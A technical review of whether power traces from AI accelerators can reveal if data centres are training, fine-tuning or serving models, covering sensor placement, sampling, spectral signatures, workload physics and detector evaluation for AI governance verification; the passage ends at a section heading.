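# Telling AI training, fine-tuning and inference apart from accelerator power traces

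## What a power trace is and who might read one

Developers train and fine-tune AI models, and run them for users, on the same kind of chip. These chips, called accelerators, are built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic and are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator's power draw rises and falls with the steps of the program it runs. A power trace is a series of readings of that draw, or of the supply current, over time. Engineers keep these traces to plan wiring and cooling. In the last few years, AI governance researchers have asked whether outsiders could also use them to tell what the machines are doing.

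Suppose an inspector has five minutes of power readings, taken twenty times a second by a meter at a data centre's input, but no access to the software, staff or network. The inspector wants to know if the machines are training a model or serving one to customers. Whether the inspector can tell depends on where the meter sits, how often it takes a reading and what counts as training.

### The workloads

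*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Training here means pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Enhancement includes fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), while low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and changes only a small set of added weights. Pretraining and both kinds of fine-tuning run in iterations, each ending with an optimiser update that changes the weights. Large runs are usually synchronous, meaning that every accelerator finishes an iteration before any starts the next.

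A deployed model runs inference, which means it answers requests without changing its weights. A language model does this in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed limits the pace. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and memory speed limits the pace. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that prefill is brief and draws more power than decode.

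Testing requires a precise line between training and everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, counts a five-second stretch as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser update. This definition covers both a small LoRA job on one chip and a frontier pretraining run, but the rules that governments have tried so far concern size. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take tens of thousands of accelerators several months. Detecting optimiser updates would therefore settle only part of the legal question, and someone would still have to work out how many chips ran and for how long.

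### Power is not utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's time or capacity that is reported as busy. It tends to rise and fall with power, but a chip may register as fully busy while it mostly waits for data from memory and draws well below its maximum power. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how programmers wrote the code. They see no simple way to calculate the rate of computation from a physical measurement. Training programs complicate the calculation because they often recompute a result instead of storing it, so the chip performs more operations than the model strictly needs.

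Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, put the difficulty into one equation:

P(t) = r(t) · F(t) + P₀(t)

Here P is power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is all other power draw, such as chip leakage, idle draw and cooling. The value of r varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, where the data is stored and the supply voltage. On an older chip process, the measured energy of single arithmetic and memory operations ranges from 0.03 to 100 picojoules. Many low-energy operations can therefore produce the same power trace as a few high-energy ones. Using NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an inspector with only the trace cannot rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in its declared number format. With the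 most generous set of extra checks, including rerunning the declared work, the figure drops to 0.059.

That result concerns the amount of computing and leaves open whether the type of computing is visible in the shape of the power curve, especially in any repeating patterns.

### Sampling, averaging and the spectrum

A meter records continuous power draw as separate readings, and its sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz). To resolve a repeating pattern, a meter must take at least two readings per repetition, so the fastest pattern it can resolve repeats at half the sampling rate, called the Nyquist limit. In datacentre simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, training iterations repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, so a meter needs about three readings a second to follow the fastest of them.

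A rhythm above the Nyquist limit shows up in the record at a false, lower frequency, which is called aliasing. For example, a 1.5 Hz rhythm looks like a 0.5 Hz rhythm to a meter that samples twice a second. The aliased rhythm is still regular, which may be why 2 Hz sampling was good enough in the simulations, where the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at that rate or faster. Aliasing can also spoil a recording. Kimpson sampled a GPU's supply current about 200,000 times a second, with no filter to remove frequencies above the Nyquist limit. During training, the aliased part added at most 0.32% to the variance of the signal, but with the chip idle it could be up to 13 times as large as the genuine part.

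Averaging is a separate matter. Many meters give the mean over a short window instead of an instantaneous value. If the window lasts τ seconds and the rhythm repeats f times a second, the averaging leaves this fraction of the swing:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When power swings at 1 Hz, an averaging window of 0.1 s preserves 98% of the swing and a window of 0.5 s preserves 64%. A one-second window removes the swing entirely, because every reading covers exactly one full cycle. A meter that delivers ten readings a second will therefore still miss this rhythm if each reading is the mean of the last second. Kimpson and colleagues ask for a window of 0.5 s or less.

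Analysts usually look for rhythms in the frequency spectrum, which splits a trace into regular waves and gives the strength of each. Steady repetition, such as the iterations of a training run, produces a narrow peak called a spectral line, while irregular activity spreads over a broad band. A trace lasting T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T apart, so five minutes of data can distinguish rhythms about 0.003 Hz apart, but five seconds can distinguish only those at least 0.2 Hz apart. A longer trace sharpens the line only if the rhythm stays constant, and in real clusters it drifts.

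### Four places to measure

The nearest sensors are inside the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second: power, temperature, two kinds of utilisation, memory in use, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. The other places to measure power are progressively further from the chip along its electricity supply.

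| Place | What the sensor reads | Typical sampling rate | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | One chip's power, temperature, memory and utilisation | About 1 Hz | Whoever runs the machine |
| Supply cable | Current into one chip | About 200,000 Hz (Kimpson); 10 million Hz in earlier work | Whoever owns the clamp-on probe |
| Rack or facility input | Sum of everything behind the meter | About 10 Hz | The facility, or an inspector who fits a separate meter |
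| Grid | A site's total, sometimes mixed with its neighbours' load | From tens of readings a second down to one every 15 minutes or more | The utility or grid operator |

On-chip counters are cheap and detailed, but every reading passes through chips and software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari accept this when the suspect is a cloud customer, who controls only the software on a rented machine. When the suspect owns the hardware, their method needs a tamper-resistant mechanism in the chip to guarantee that the readings are genuine. The counters are also slow. At one reading a second, the Nyquist limit is 0.5 Hz, which is at the bottom of the range of iteration rates in the datacentre simulations. A classifier that uses the counters therefore has to rely mainly on average levels, slower changes and readings other than power.

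A current probe, a sensor clamped around a supply cable, does not rely on the operator's software. Kimpson's probe is fast enough to detect detail within a single iteration, though it measures current, not power, and responds only to changes. To keep margins of error small, an inspector might need a sensor on every accelerator. Baker and colleagues put the total at millions of sensors; by one estimate, NVIDIA was to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 GPUs in 2024 alone. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less precise. Farther from the accelerators, power supplies and energy storage can smooth the signal, and other jobs behind the same meter dilute it.

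The operator also has reason to distrust the measuring device, since a box that an inspector attaches to a rival state's computers could hide equipment for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that all sides have vetted, physical scans of the finished devices, and strict limits on what the devices may transmit. They also suggest enclosures that reveal tampering, to protect the inspector.

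### Who wants to know

Cloud companies could read power traces most easily, because they already know which hardware a customer has rented and for how long, and they commonly record power and network traffic to keep their machines running well. Heim and colleagues want them to act as intermediaries for regulators and use such records to check customers' claims about their work, without opening customers' code or data. This would work less well where an AI developer owns the data centre, since the developer would be checking itself.

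Treaty inspectors would have whatever access the treaty grants, perhaps a sensor on every rack, regular visits, or a limited look at code. Utilities own their meters but cannot see the software. They care about the type of workload mainly because it helps explain swings in power, which can strain equipment when thousands of accelerators step up and down together. Outside analysts, including foreign intelligence services and independent researchers, have the least information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by the access they require and separates out those that need little or none, a group that could not include a fast meter inside a data centre.

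### Why rules on training depend on the distinction

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the first detailed plan for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. A chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which inspectors could later match against a developer's records of its training runs. The plan does not use power measurements. It is meant for domestic regulators as well as states that check on one another. Shavit acknowledges a gap in the plan, which is that accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is "no straightforward way" to determine whether a given chip is running a training job. Until someone finds one, some chips must be exempt, and the plan's guarantee covers only chips that their owners open to monitoring.

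Heim and colleagues list power draw among the measurements that may separate inference from training, and they are fairly optimistic about large workloads. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a much harder opponent, a state with ample resources and a reason to cheat. In that case, they call classification from power and similar measurements "likely difficult", though perhaps feasible. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector confirms that the program is inference and records the chip's power draw while it runs. After that, the inspector needs only the power trace to check that the draw stays close enough to this baseline. Kimpson's experiment is a first test of this idea.

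Baker and colleagues come at the problem from the other side. Of their six layers of verification, three are technical (security features in the chip, taps on the network, and analogue sensors such as power meters) and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. With analogue sensors they would do compute accounting, which means checking that the work an operator has declared explains nearly all the computing that took place. In the simplest version:

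chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

A chip with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can do at most 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. If the operator declares 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the inspector assumes 50% utilisation, the declaration accounts for about 556,000 chip-hours. If the sensors show 800,000 active chip-hours, about 244,000 are unexplained. The sensors only have to show that a chip was active, so nobody needs to recognise training from the rhythm of its power draw. However, someone must verify the declared work separately, for instance by rerunning parts of it on computers that both sides trust. Another version of the method counts a chip-hour as explained only if its power trace matches the signature of a declared workload.

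Some proposals from 2026 continue this approach, while others focus on something other than power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates the Scher and Thiergart plan for a general audience. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping a cluster's network traffic and keeping the record as evidence of how the owner used the cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the aim from computing to research, since better algorithms could undo a limit on hardware.

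The distinction between training and inference may matter less over time. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a pretraining run as a proxy for danger, but expect it to become less reliable because much of the risk may come from later training or from inference on existing models. An agreement that also restricted inference would have less use for a detector that only tells training from inference.

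### How to read the test scores

Most studies of the question report their results as a few percentages. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of training observations that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of other observations that it wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all observations that it classifies correctly, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so a detector needs both to be high to score well. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

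For undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari report 98.90% recall, a 3.06% false-alarm rate, 97.39% precision, 98.21% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.982. But more than half the runs in their collection are training. If only 10 in 1,000 observations were training, the same detector would flag all or nearly all of those 10, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Its accuracy would still be 97%, while a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging detectors of rare violations, and the false-alarm rate matters most. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that even a 5% error rate may be too high for a workload classifier when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

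False alarms also add up over time. A day contains 288 five-minute observations, so a 1% false-alarm rate on each would give about three false alarms a day from a single meter. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also evaluate their facility detector over a full day, limiting the chance of a false alarm in that period to 0.1%. Kimpson raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look suspicious, and counts alarms per hour of monitoring.

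A classifier's test results also depend on the labelled examples it was trained on. If the test contains further runs of the same programs on the same chips, the classifier may succeed by recognising those programs. Stricter tests use a family of models or a type of hardware that was excluded from training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs when its training data included the GPU type being tested. When it was trained on one type of data-centre chip and tested on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. When it was trained only on a consumer graphics card, accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

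## What training, fine-tuning and inference should look like, from how they compute

A difference in power draw that follows from how two workloads compute should persist when the model or chip changes, while a quirk of a few example programs may not. The main thing to know about a program is what limits its speed, because an accelerator draws the most power when its arithmetic units are busy and less when they wait for data from memory or other chips.

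A rough calculation shows how many tokens a chip must process at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of power traces from fine-tuning and serving, lists the NVIDIA H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. The chip therefore needs about 295 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, which makes one operation per byte per token. The threshold is therefore about 295 tokens. If the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, arithmetic limits its speed and power is high, whereas if it processes ten, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory.

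### One training iteration

In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model layer by layer, and each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Wang and colleagues' default set-up gives each process 8 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each weight is applied to 8,192 tokens, far above the dividing line. Power rises towards the chip's maximum. At the end of the pass, the program compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were.

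The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to find the gradients, which give the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. If a layer computes Y = XW in the forward pass, with X its input and W its weights, the backward pass needs two products of the same size:

∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y) Wᵀ and ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ (∂L/∂Y)

The backward pass does two calculations at each layer. One passes the error back to the previous layer, and the other gives the gradient for the weights, so the backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Because the chip is already near its power limit, the extra work lengthens the stretch of high power rather than raising the peak. Recomputing parts of the forward pass to save memory, as *GreedySnake* (2025) describes, lengthens this stretch further. Recomputing all of it would raise the total arithmetic from three times that of the forward pass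 to four times, also without adding a new phase to the power trace.

The accelerators, which have worked on different pieces of text, then combine their gradients, usually in an operation called an all-reduce. Network speed limits this step, and power falls. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, stress that accelerators in a synchronous run also wait for one another at the all-reduce, so the whole cluster changes phase together. They idealise an H100 as drawing 700 W while computing and 100 W while communicating.

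One source, *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), instead describes a brief, large spike in power during the exchange, as traffic saturates the network. Power would be expected to fall because the arithmetic units are idle, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, also reports that computing takes much more power than communication. The direction matters little to someone looking only for a repeating pattern, since a spike once per iteration would also produce a spectral line.

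How far power falls matters more, and that depends on the software and the type of model. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, points out that modern training programs overlap communication with computation, which raises the minimum power and makes the swing smaller. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, spend well over half of each iteration computing. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and Chaudhary and colleagues report that their training can spend more than half the time communicating.

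The iteration ends with the optimiser update. The accelerator reads each weight, its gradient and some stored running averages, computes new values and writes them back. This takes only a few operations per byte, so memory speed should limit the step and power should dip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) gives this explanation for the short, deep dip that it uses to recognise training. Inference has no backward pass or optimiser update.

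The dip could blur into the backward pass, because a program can update each layer as soon as its gradient is ready. *GreedySnake* gives a reason this often does not happen. Developers usually clip the gradients to keep training stable, scaling them down when their combined size is too large. The program cannot compute that size until the backward pass is complete, so the update has to wait.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training must use three times as much energy per token as inference, because a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass and training needs both. They add that an operator cannot avoid this without giving up the weight update. The arithmetic is sound, at least for full training, but it makes a weaker test because a power meter does not count tokens and the energy per token of inference varies widely. Wang and colleagues found that serving 256 requests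 at once instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72, far more than the threefold difference between training and inference.

### Slower rhythms in a training run

According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), language models typically train on about 1 to 10 million tokens per update. This is usually more than the accelerators can hold at once, so the program splits the batch into smaller pieces, runs a forward and backward pass on each, adds up the gradients and then updates the weights once. With this technique, called gradient accumulation, each iteration in the trace contains several quick forward-backward pairs.

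It also changes the cadence. Suppose a forward-backward pair takes 0.5 s, and the gradient exchange and update together take 0.4 s. With one pair per update, the iteration lasts 0.9 s and the cadence is 1.1 Hz. With four pairs, it lasts 2.4 s and the cadence is 0.42 Hz, with a fainter ripple once per pair. The model and chips are the same, so an observer can infer little from the cadence alone about what is being trained.

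Checkpoints cause slower power changes still. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages, from which a run can restart after a failure. In the fine-tuning runs of Wang and colleagues, computation largely paused during each save and power dropped to a plateau. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such changes, reports that a checkpoint, restart or fault occurs every few minutes in large clusters, often at unpredictable times, and that a cluster may shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second. Regular, deep drops in power would support other evidence of training, but their absence proves little, since some systems now save while training continues. *GoCkpt* (2025), for example, spreads each save over several iterations.

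### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning runs the same four phases as pretraining, with the same ratio of backward to forward arithmetic. LoRA changes the ratio, because the program still has to pass the error back through the frozen original weights but can skip their weight gradients. Wang and colleagues write the arithmetic as

forward = F_lin + F_att + F_ad

backward = F_lin + 2F_att + 2F_ad

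where F_lin is the arithmetic of the original weight matrices, F_att that of attention (the step that relates tokens to one another) and F_ad that of the small added matrices. When F_lin is by far the largest term, the backward pass costs about as much as the forward pass, and the whole iteration takes about two units instead of three.

LoRA also has far fewer gradients to exchange and weights to update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a correspondingly short optimiser dip, which makes LoRA harder to detect. A current probe that can track changes within an iteration might pick up these differences, but a meter that takes ten readings a second would miss most of them.

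### A request, and then thousands

Inference has two phases: prefill, which is limited by arithmetic speed, and decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. In prefill, a prompt of a thousand tokens is enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. Each decode step adds only one token per request, but the accelerator must reread the model's weights and the stored results for the conversation so far. A batch of 32 requests gives only about 32 operations per byte of weights, roughly a tenth of what the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

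Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, put prefill at 80–90% of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40–60%. A single request should therefore produce a short burst followed by a long, lower plateau. Some operators now run prefill and decode on separate accelerators, so one chip may show only bursts and another only the plateau. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes decode power in such a system as flat and, for mixture-of-experts models, staying below the chip's ceiling.

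Prefill and the computing phases of training overlap in power level, so a single reading of 600 W from an H100 could come from either. The timing of power changes is more useful. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, which adds new requests and removes finished ones at every decode step instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. Kimpson and colleagues argue that these constant changes to the batch keep decode steps from settling into a fixed frequency, so they expect decode's power fluctuations to spread over a broad band of frequencies.

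On a busy server, prefill for one user often runs alongside decode for others. Wilkins and colleagues therefore predict power from the number of requests in progress and how much that number has just changed. A rise means that new prompts have arrived and prefill is under way. Users send requests independently of one another, so bursts of prefill come at irregular times.

The exception is when a program keeps a fixed number of requests of similar length in progress. The requests tend to finish together and the next group starts together, and Wang and colleagues found that this produces a regular rhythm. Batch inference, where no users are waiting for answers, can behave like this.

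Demand for inference rises and falls over the day. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a hall of 240 servers using a day of request data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Power peaked in the afternoon at 0.75 MW, against an average of 0.63 MW, and fell towards idle overnight. It did not follow demand exactly, because requests queue during a surge and power levels off once the GPUs are at capacity. Pretraining does not serve user requests, so its power need not follow the working day, and a run may continue for weeks.

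### The Ko and Zhu model

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned this picture of training into a model that can generate artificial power traces. They wanted to know if AI data centres could set off oscillations in the grid, but Kimpson and colleagues later adapted the model to test their facility detector. It reduces each iteration to a high phase, for computing, and a low phase, for communication and other waiting. Iteration i lasts

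Tᵢ = 1 / [f₀(1 + ξᵢ)]

where f₀ is the run's usual cadence and ξᵢ is a small random change, drawn afresh for each iteration. The high phase takes up a fraction rᵢ of this time and the low phase the rest. Power in the two phases is

P_high(t) = P̂ [1 + Δᵢ + η(t)]

P_low(t) = P̂ [1 − Dᵢ + η′(t)]

Here P̂ is the normal power of the high phase, Δᵢ shifts the high level a little from one iteration to the next, and Dᵢ is the depth of the drop. The terms η(t) and η′(t) are rapid noise within each phase. The same equations describe fine-tuning, with different parameter values.

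| Quantity | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, f₀ | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
| High phase as a share of the cycle, r | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in the low phase, D | 30% | 80% |
| Random variation in cadence, ξ (standard deviation) | 10% | 10% |
| Variation in power level between iterations (standard deviation) | 5% | 3% |
| Noise within the high phase (standard deviation) | 2–5% | 1–3% |
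| Noise within the low phase (standard deviation) | 1–3% | 0.5–2% |

Take a training run with a normal high level of 100 MW, a cadence of 1 Hz and a high phase of 70%. It draws about 100 MW for 0.7 s and 70 MW for 0.3 s, an average of 91 MW. Chaudhary and colleagues give the strength of the main spectral line for a square wave like this one. If the power swings by ΔP and the high phase takes up a fraction d of the cycle, the wave at the iteration cadence has an amplitude of

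(2ΔP/π) · sin(πd)

which comes to about 15 MW here. Weaker lines appear at 2 Hz, 3 Hz and so on. With a drop of 80 MW and a high phase of 80%, typical of the model's fine-tuning jobs, the amplitude would be 30 MW. Watt for watt, then, fine-tuning has the stronger line in this model.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that random variation in iteration length broadens the line to about 2πσ²f₀, where σ is the 10% in the table. For f₀ = 1 Hz, the width is 0.06 Hz, about twenty times the finest detail that five minutes of data can resolve. Real runs also speed up and slow down for longer periods, because every iteration waits for the slowest accelerator. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The original model has no such drift, so Kimpson and colleagues added it.

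Ko and Zhu had no measurements from the kind of data centre they were modelling and took their numbers from the literature. They took the training cadence from reports linking data centres to grid oscillations near 1 Hz, the length of the high phase from studies of GPU activity, and the 30% drop from published measurements of language-model workloads. They assumed some of the noise levels. They compared the resulting traces with public ones by eye, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them that the patterns matched their experience. These checks reasonably support the general shape of the traces, but they do not show that the ranges are right.

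Other sources give quite different ranges. Le Roux Tardif cites measured iterations of 2 to 6 seconds, or about 0.17–0.5 Hz, at or below the bottom of Ko and Zhu's range for training. Chaudhary and colleagues cite swings that repeat every second to every tens of seconds. Their own idealised drop, from 700 W to 100 W, is 86%, which they chose as an upper limit. They point out that real chips stay above idle while communicating, that iteration times vary and that power smoothing rounds off the steps, all of which weaken the line.

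The fine-tuning numbers look less reliable than those for training. The arithmetic of fine-tuning gives no reason to expect a deeper drop in power than in pretraining, and LoRA might spend less time waiting on the network because it has little to exchange. Ko and Zhu also model only the early part of a fine-tuning job. They say that power becomes high and steady later because of the reduced learning rate (the size of the steps by which the weights change). This explanation is doubtful, because a small step takes as much arithmetic as a large one.

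### Adding up thousands of chips

Suppose that 10,000 accelerators each have a power swing of 200 W. If they all rise and fall together, the swings add directly:

10,000 × 200 W = 2 MW

If each fluctuates independently, one chip's rise often coincides with another's fall. What adds up in that case is the variance, the square of the typical fluctuation. The total variance is 10,000 times that of one chip, and the typical size of the combined fluctuation is its square root:

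√10,000 × 200 W = 100 × 200 W = 20 kW

If the 10,000 chips draw 500 W each on average, the site draws 5 MW. The synchronised swing of 2 MW is 40% of that, while the independent swing of 20 kW is 0.4%. The gap widens as chips are added, because the synchronised swing of N chips is √N times as large as the independent one. Chaudhary and colleagues apply the synchronised case to 100,000 H100s, with a swing of 600 W each and 10% losses in the power supply, and get a total swing of 66.7 MW.

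The synchronised figure requires all the chips to work on one job, with a barrier in every iteration, and to spend the same part of the cycle computing. It also assumes that no battery or smoothing system sits between them and the meter. The independent figure requires that nothing pushes the chips up or down together, which is a strong condition. If ρ is the average correlation between pairs of chips and a the typical fluctuation of one, the total is

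a · √[N + N(N − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of just 1%, the 20 kW becomes about 200 kW.

In practice, the power draws of servers running inference are partly correlated. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a hall of 240 servers, in which the standard deviation of power was 58.3% of the mean for one server and 12.7% for the whole hall. If the servers had been fully independent, the figure for the hall would have been 3.8%. Each server received its requests at randomly shifted times, but the hall still followed a daily cycle, and a swing shared by all the servers does not average out. Because that swing lasts hours, it adds almost nothing at the frequencies where training iterations repeat.

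Separate training jobs may not be independent either. Le Roux Tardif studied jobs that share a power limit and slow down whenever their combined demand exceeds it. If the control system reacts quickly, the jobs drift out of step, and in simulations their combined demand fluctuated 16–35% less than that of unconnected jobs. If the control system lags by more than half an iteration, the jobs can fall into step. Nearly identical jobs can also lock together at a multiple of their cadence, even when the control system is fast enough to prevent ordinary locking. These results come from equations and simulations, without data from a real facility.

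There is some practical evidence that power peaks coincide in training and mostly occur at different times in inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that operators could safely plan for about 3% more equipment than the power supply could run at full load if the equipment was used for training, and about 21% more if it was used for inference.

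### What should be easy to tell apart, and what hard

The clearest contrast should be between one large synchronous training run and interactive serving on a similar number of chips. The training run concentrates megawatts of fluctuation near one frequency. Serving produces much less total fluctuation, spread over many frequencies, and its average power rises and falls with users' daily activity. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), written for data-centre operators, likewise says that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. Ko and Zhu left inference out of their model because they considered it small, intermittent and usually housed on separate equipment, so their equations alone cannot quantify the contrast.

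Fine-tuning and pretraining should be much harder to tell apart. Full fine-tuning differs from pretraining in the text, the length of the job and usually the number of chips, none of which changes the order of the phases. In Ko and Zhu's model, a job with a cadence of 0.6 Hz and a high phase of 75% could be either. Only the depth of the drop would distinguish them, and that is the least certain of their numbers. A detector that did well on artificial traces from this model might only have learned the model's assumptions.

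The number of accelerators at work should also be hard to tell from a power trace. A trace from one chip in a synchronous run shows the rhythm it shares with the others, but not how many others there are. A facility meter shows the combined swing, but a 2 MW swing could come from 10,000 chips that each swing by 200 W or from about 3,300 that each swing by 600 W. An accelerator that trains a small model alone has no gradients to exchange, so its trace lacks the long communication phase, and an observer has to recognise training by the optimiser dip instead.

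Many small jobs are even harder for a facility meter to detect. If the same 10,000 chips run 1,250 separate fine-tuning jobs on eight chips each, each job's power swings by 1.6 kW. If their timing is independent, the total fluctuation is √1,250 × 1.6 kW, or about 57 kW, spread over as many cadences as there are kinds of job. That is about a thirty-fifth of the swing from a single synchronous run, even though every chip in the building is training.

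## Power measured on single accelerators and servers

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which program is running, so every power trace can be labelled reliably. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power of a server with eight H100 GPUs once a minute. They trained an image classifier from scratch and fine-tuned a model that answers questions about pictures, built on the language model Llama 2 13B. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW. The fine-tuning run peaked at about 8.4 kW, as did a stress test that fully loaded every GPU and CPU. The run's median power was 7.92 kW, almost the same as in a stress test of the GPUs alone.

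These measurements only partly support the common belief that training draws high, steady power while inference draws low, bursty power. The fine-tuning run did draw high power, but one-minute readings cannot show whether it was steady, because some 10 to 90 iterations pass between readings at the cadences in the previous section. The image classifier did not draw high power. Its median was 4.68 kW with batches of 512 images and 6.26 kW with batches of 4,096, on the same server and with the same model and data.

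Most faster measurements come from the sensor inside each GPU, which has flaws of its own.

### What the built-in sensor leaves out

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs measure current with small resistors on the circuit board. Users read the result through NVIDIA's management library, NVML, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs with a program that switched between full load and idle at known times. For the cards they had physical access to, they also took 5,000 readings a second from an external meter.

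An A100 or H100 produces a new power reading about every 100 ms, but each reading averages only the last 25 ms, so the other 75 ms go unrecorded. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with a central processor, the averaging window is 20 ms, and the "instant" reading appears to include the processor's power.

The gap has little effect on measurements of a pattern that repeats once a second, but it can hide a short event such as the dip at an optimiser update. A 50 ms dip that begins at a random moment has a one-in-four chance of falling entirely between two windows, so it would appear in some iterations but not others.

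The H100 also offers an average over the past second, which the ordinary power query returns. On the A100, the same query returns the 25 ms value, so it can give a rougher trace on the older chip even if both chips draw power in the same way. One-second averaging removes a 1 Hz rhythm and turns a 400 W spike lasting 0.2 s into an 80 W bump.

The reported power level can also be wrong. NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found a proportional error of roughly ±5%, which is up to 35 W on a 700 W chip. The percentage error stays nearly constant for any one card, so readings from two workloads on the same card can be compared well. A 30 W difference between two cards may come only from differences in their resistors.

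Software between the sensor and the user can also distort a trace. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image models on an H100 and polled nvidia-smi ten times a second alongside an external meter. In 39% of the epochs (passes through the training data), nvidia-smi returned ten readings or fewer, although these epochs lasted 11.8 s on average and should have produced about 118 readings each. Its readings showed spells of low power during these epochs that did not appear in the external meter's data.

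The tool's energy readings had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's for whole training runs, but only 0.64 for energy per epoch. In a follow-up with 20 models, reading NVML directly raised the per-epoch correlation to 0.99. The tool's totals were therefore about right, but it did not accurately record how energy use varied during a run, which matters more for identifying a workload.

Averaged power readings also lag on other chips. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports a test in which the load on an MI250X alternated each second between idle and full power. The averaged reading took a few seconds to register a change fully, and by then the load had already changed again.

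Researchers who control the program can work around these limits. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes how they lengthen short calculations by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the GPU's running total of energy because one-second power averages cannot resolve short periods of decode. An outside observer cannot lengthen someone else's program, and an energy total for a longer period does not show how power varied within it.

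### The LLM-PowerTrace measurements

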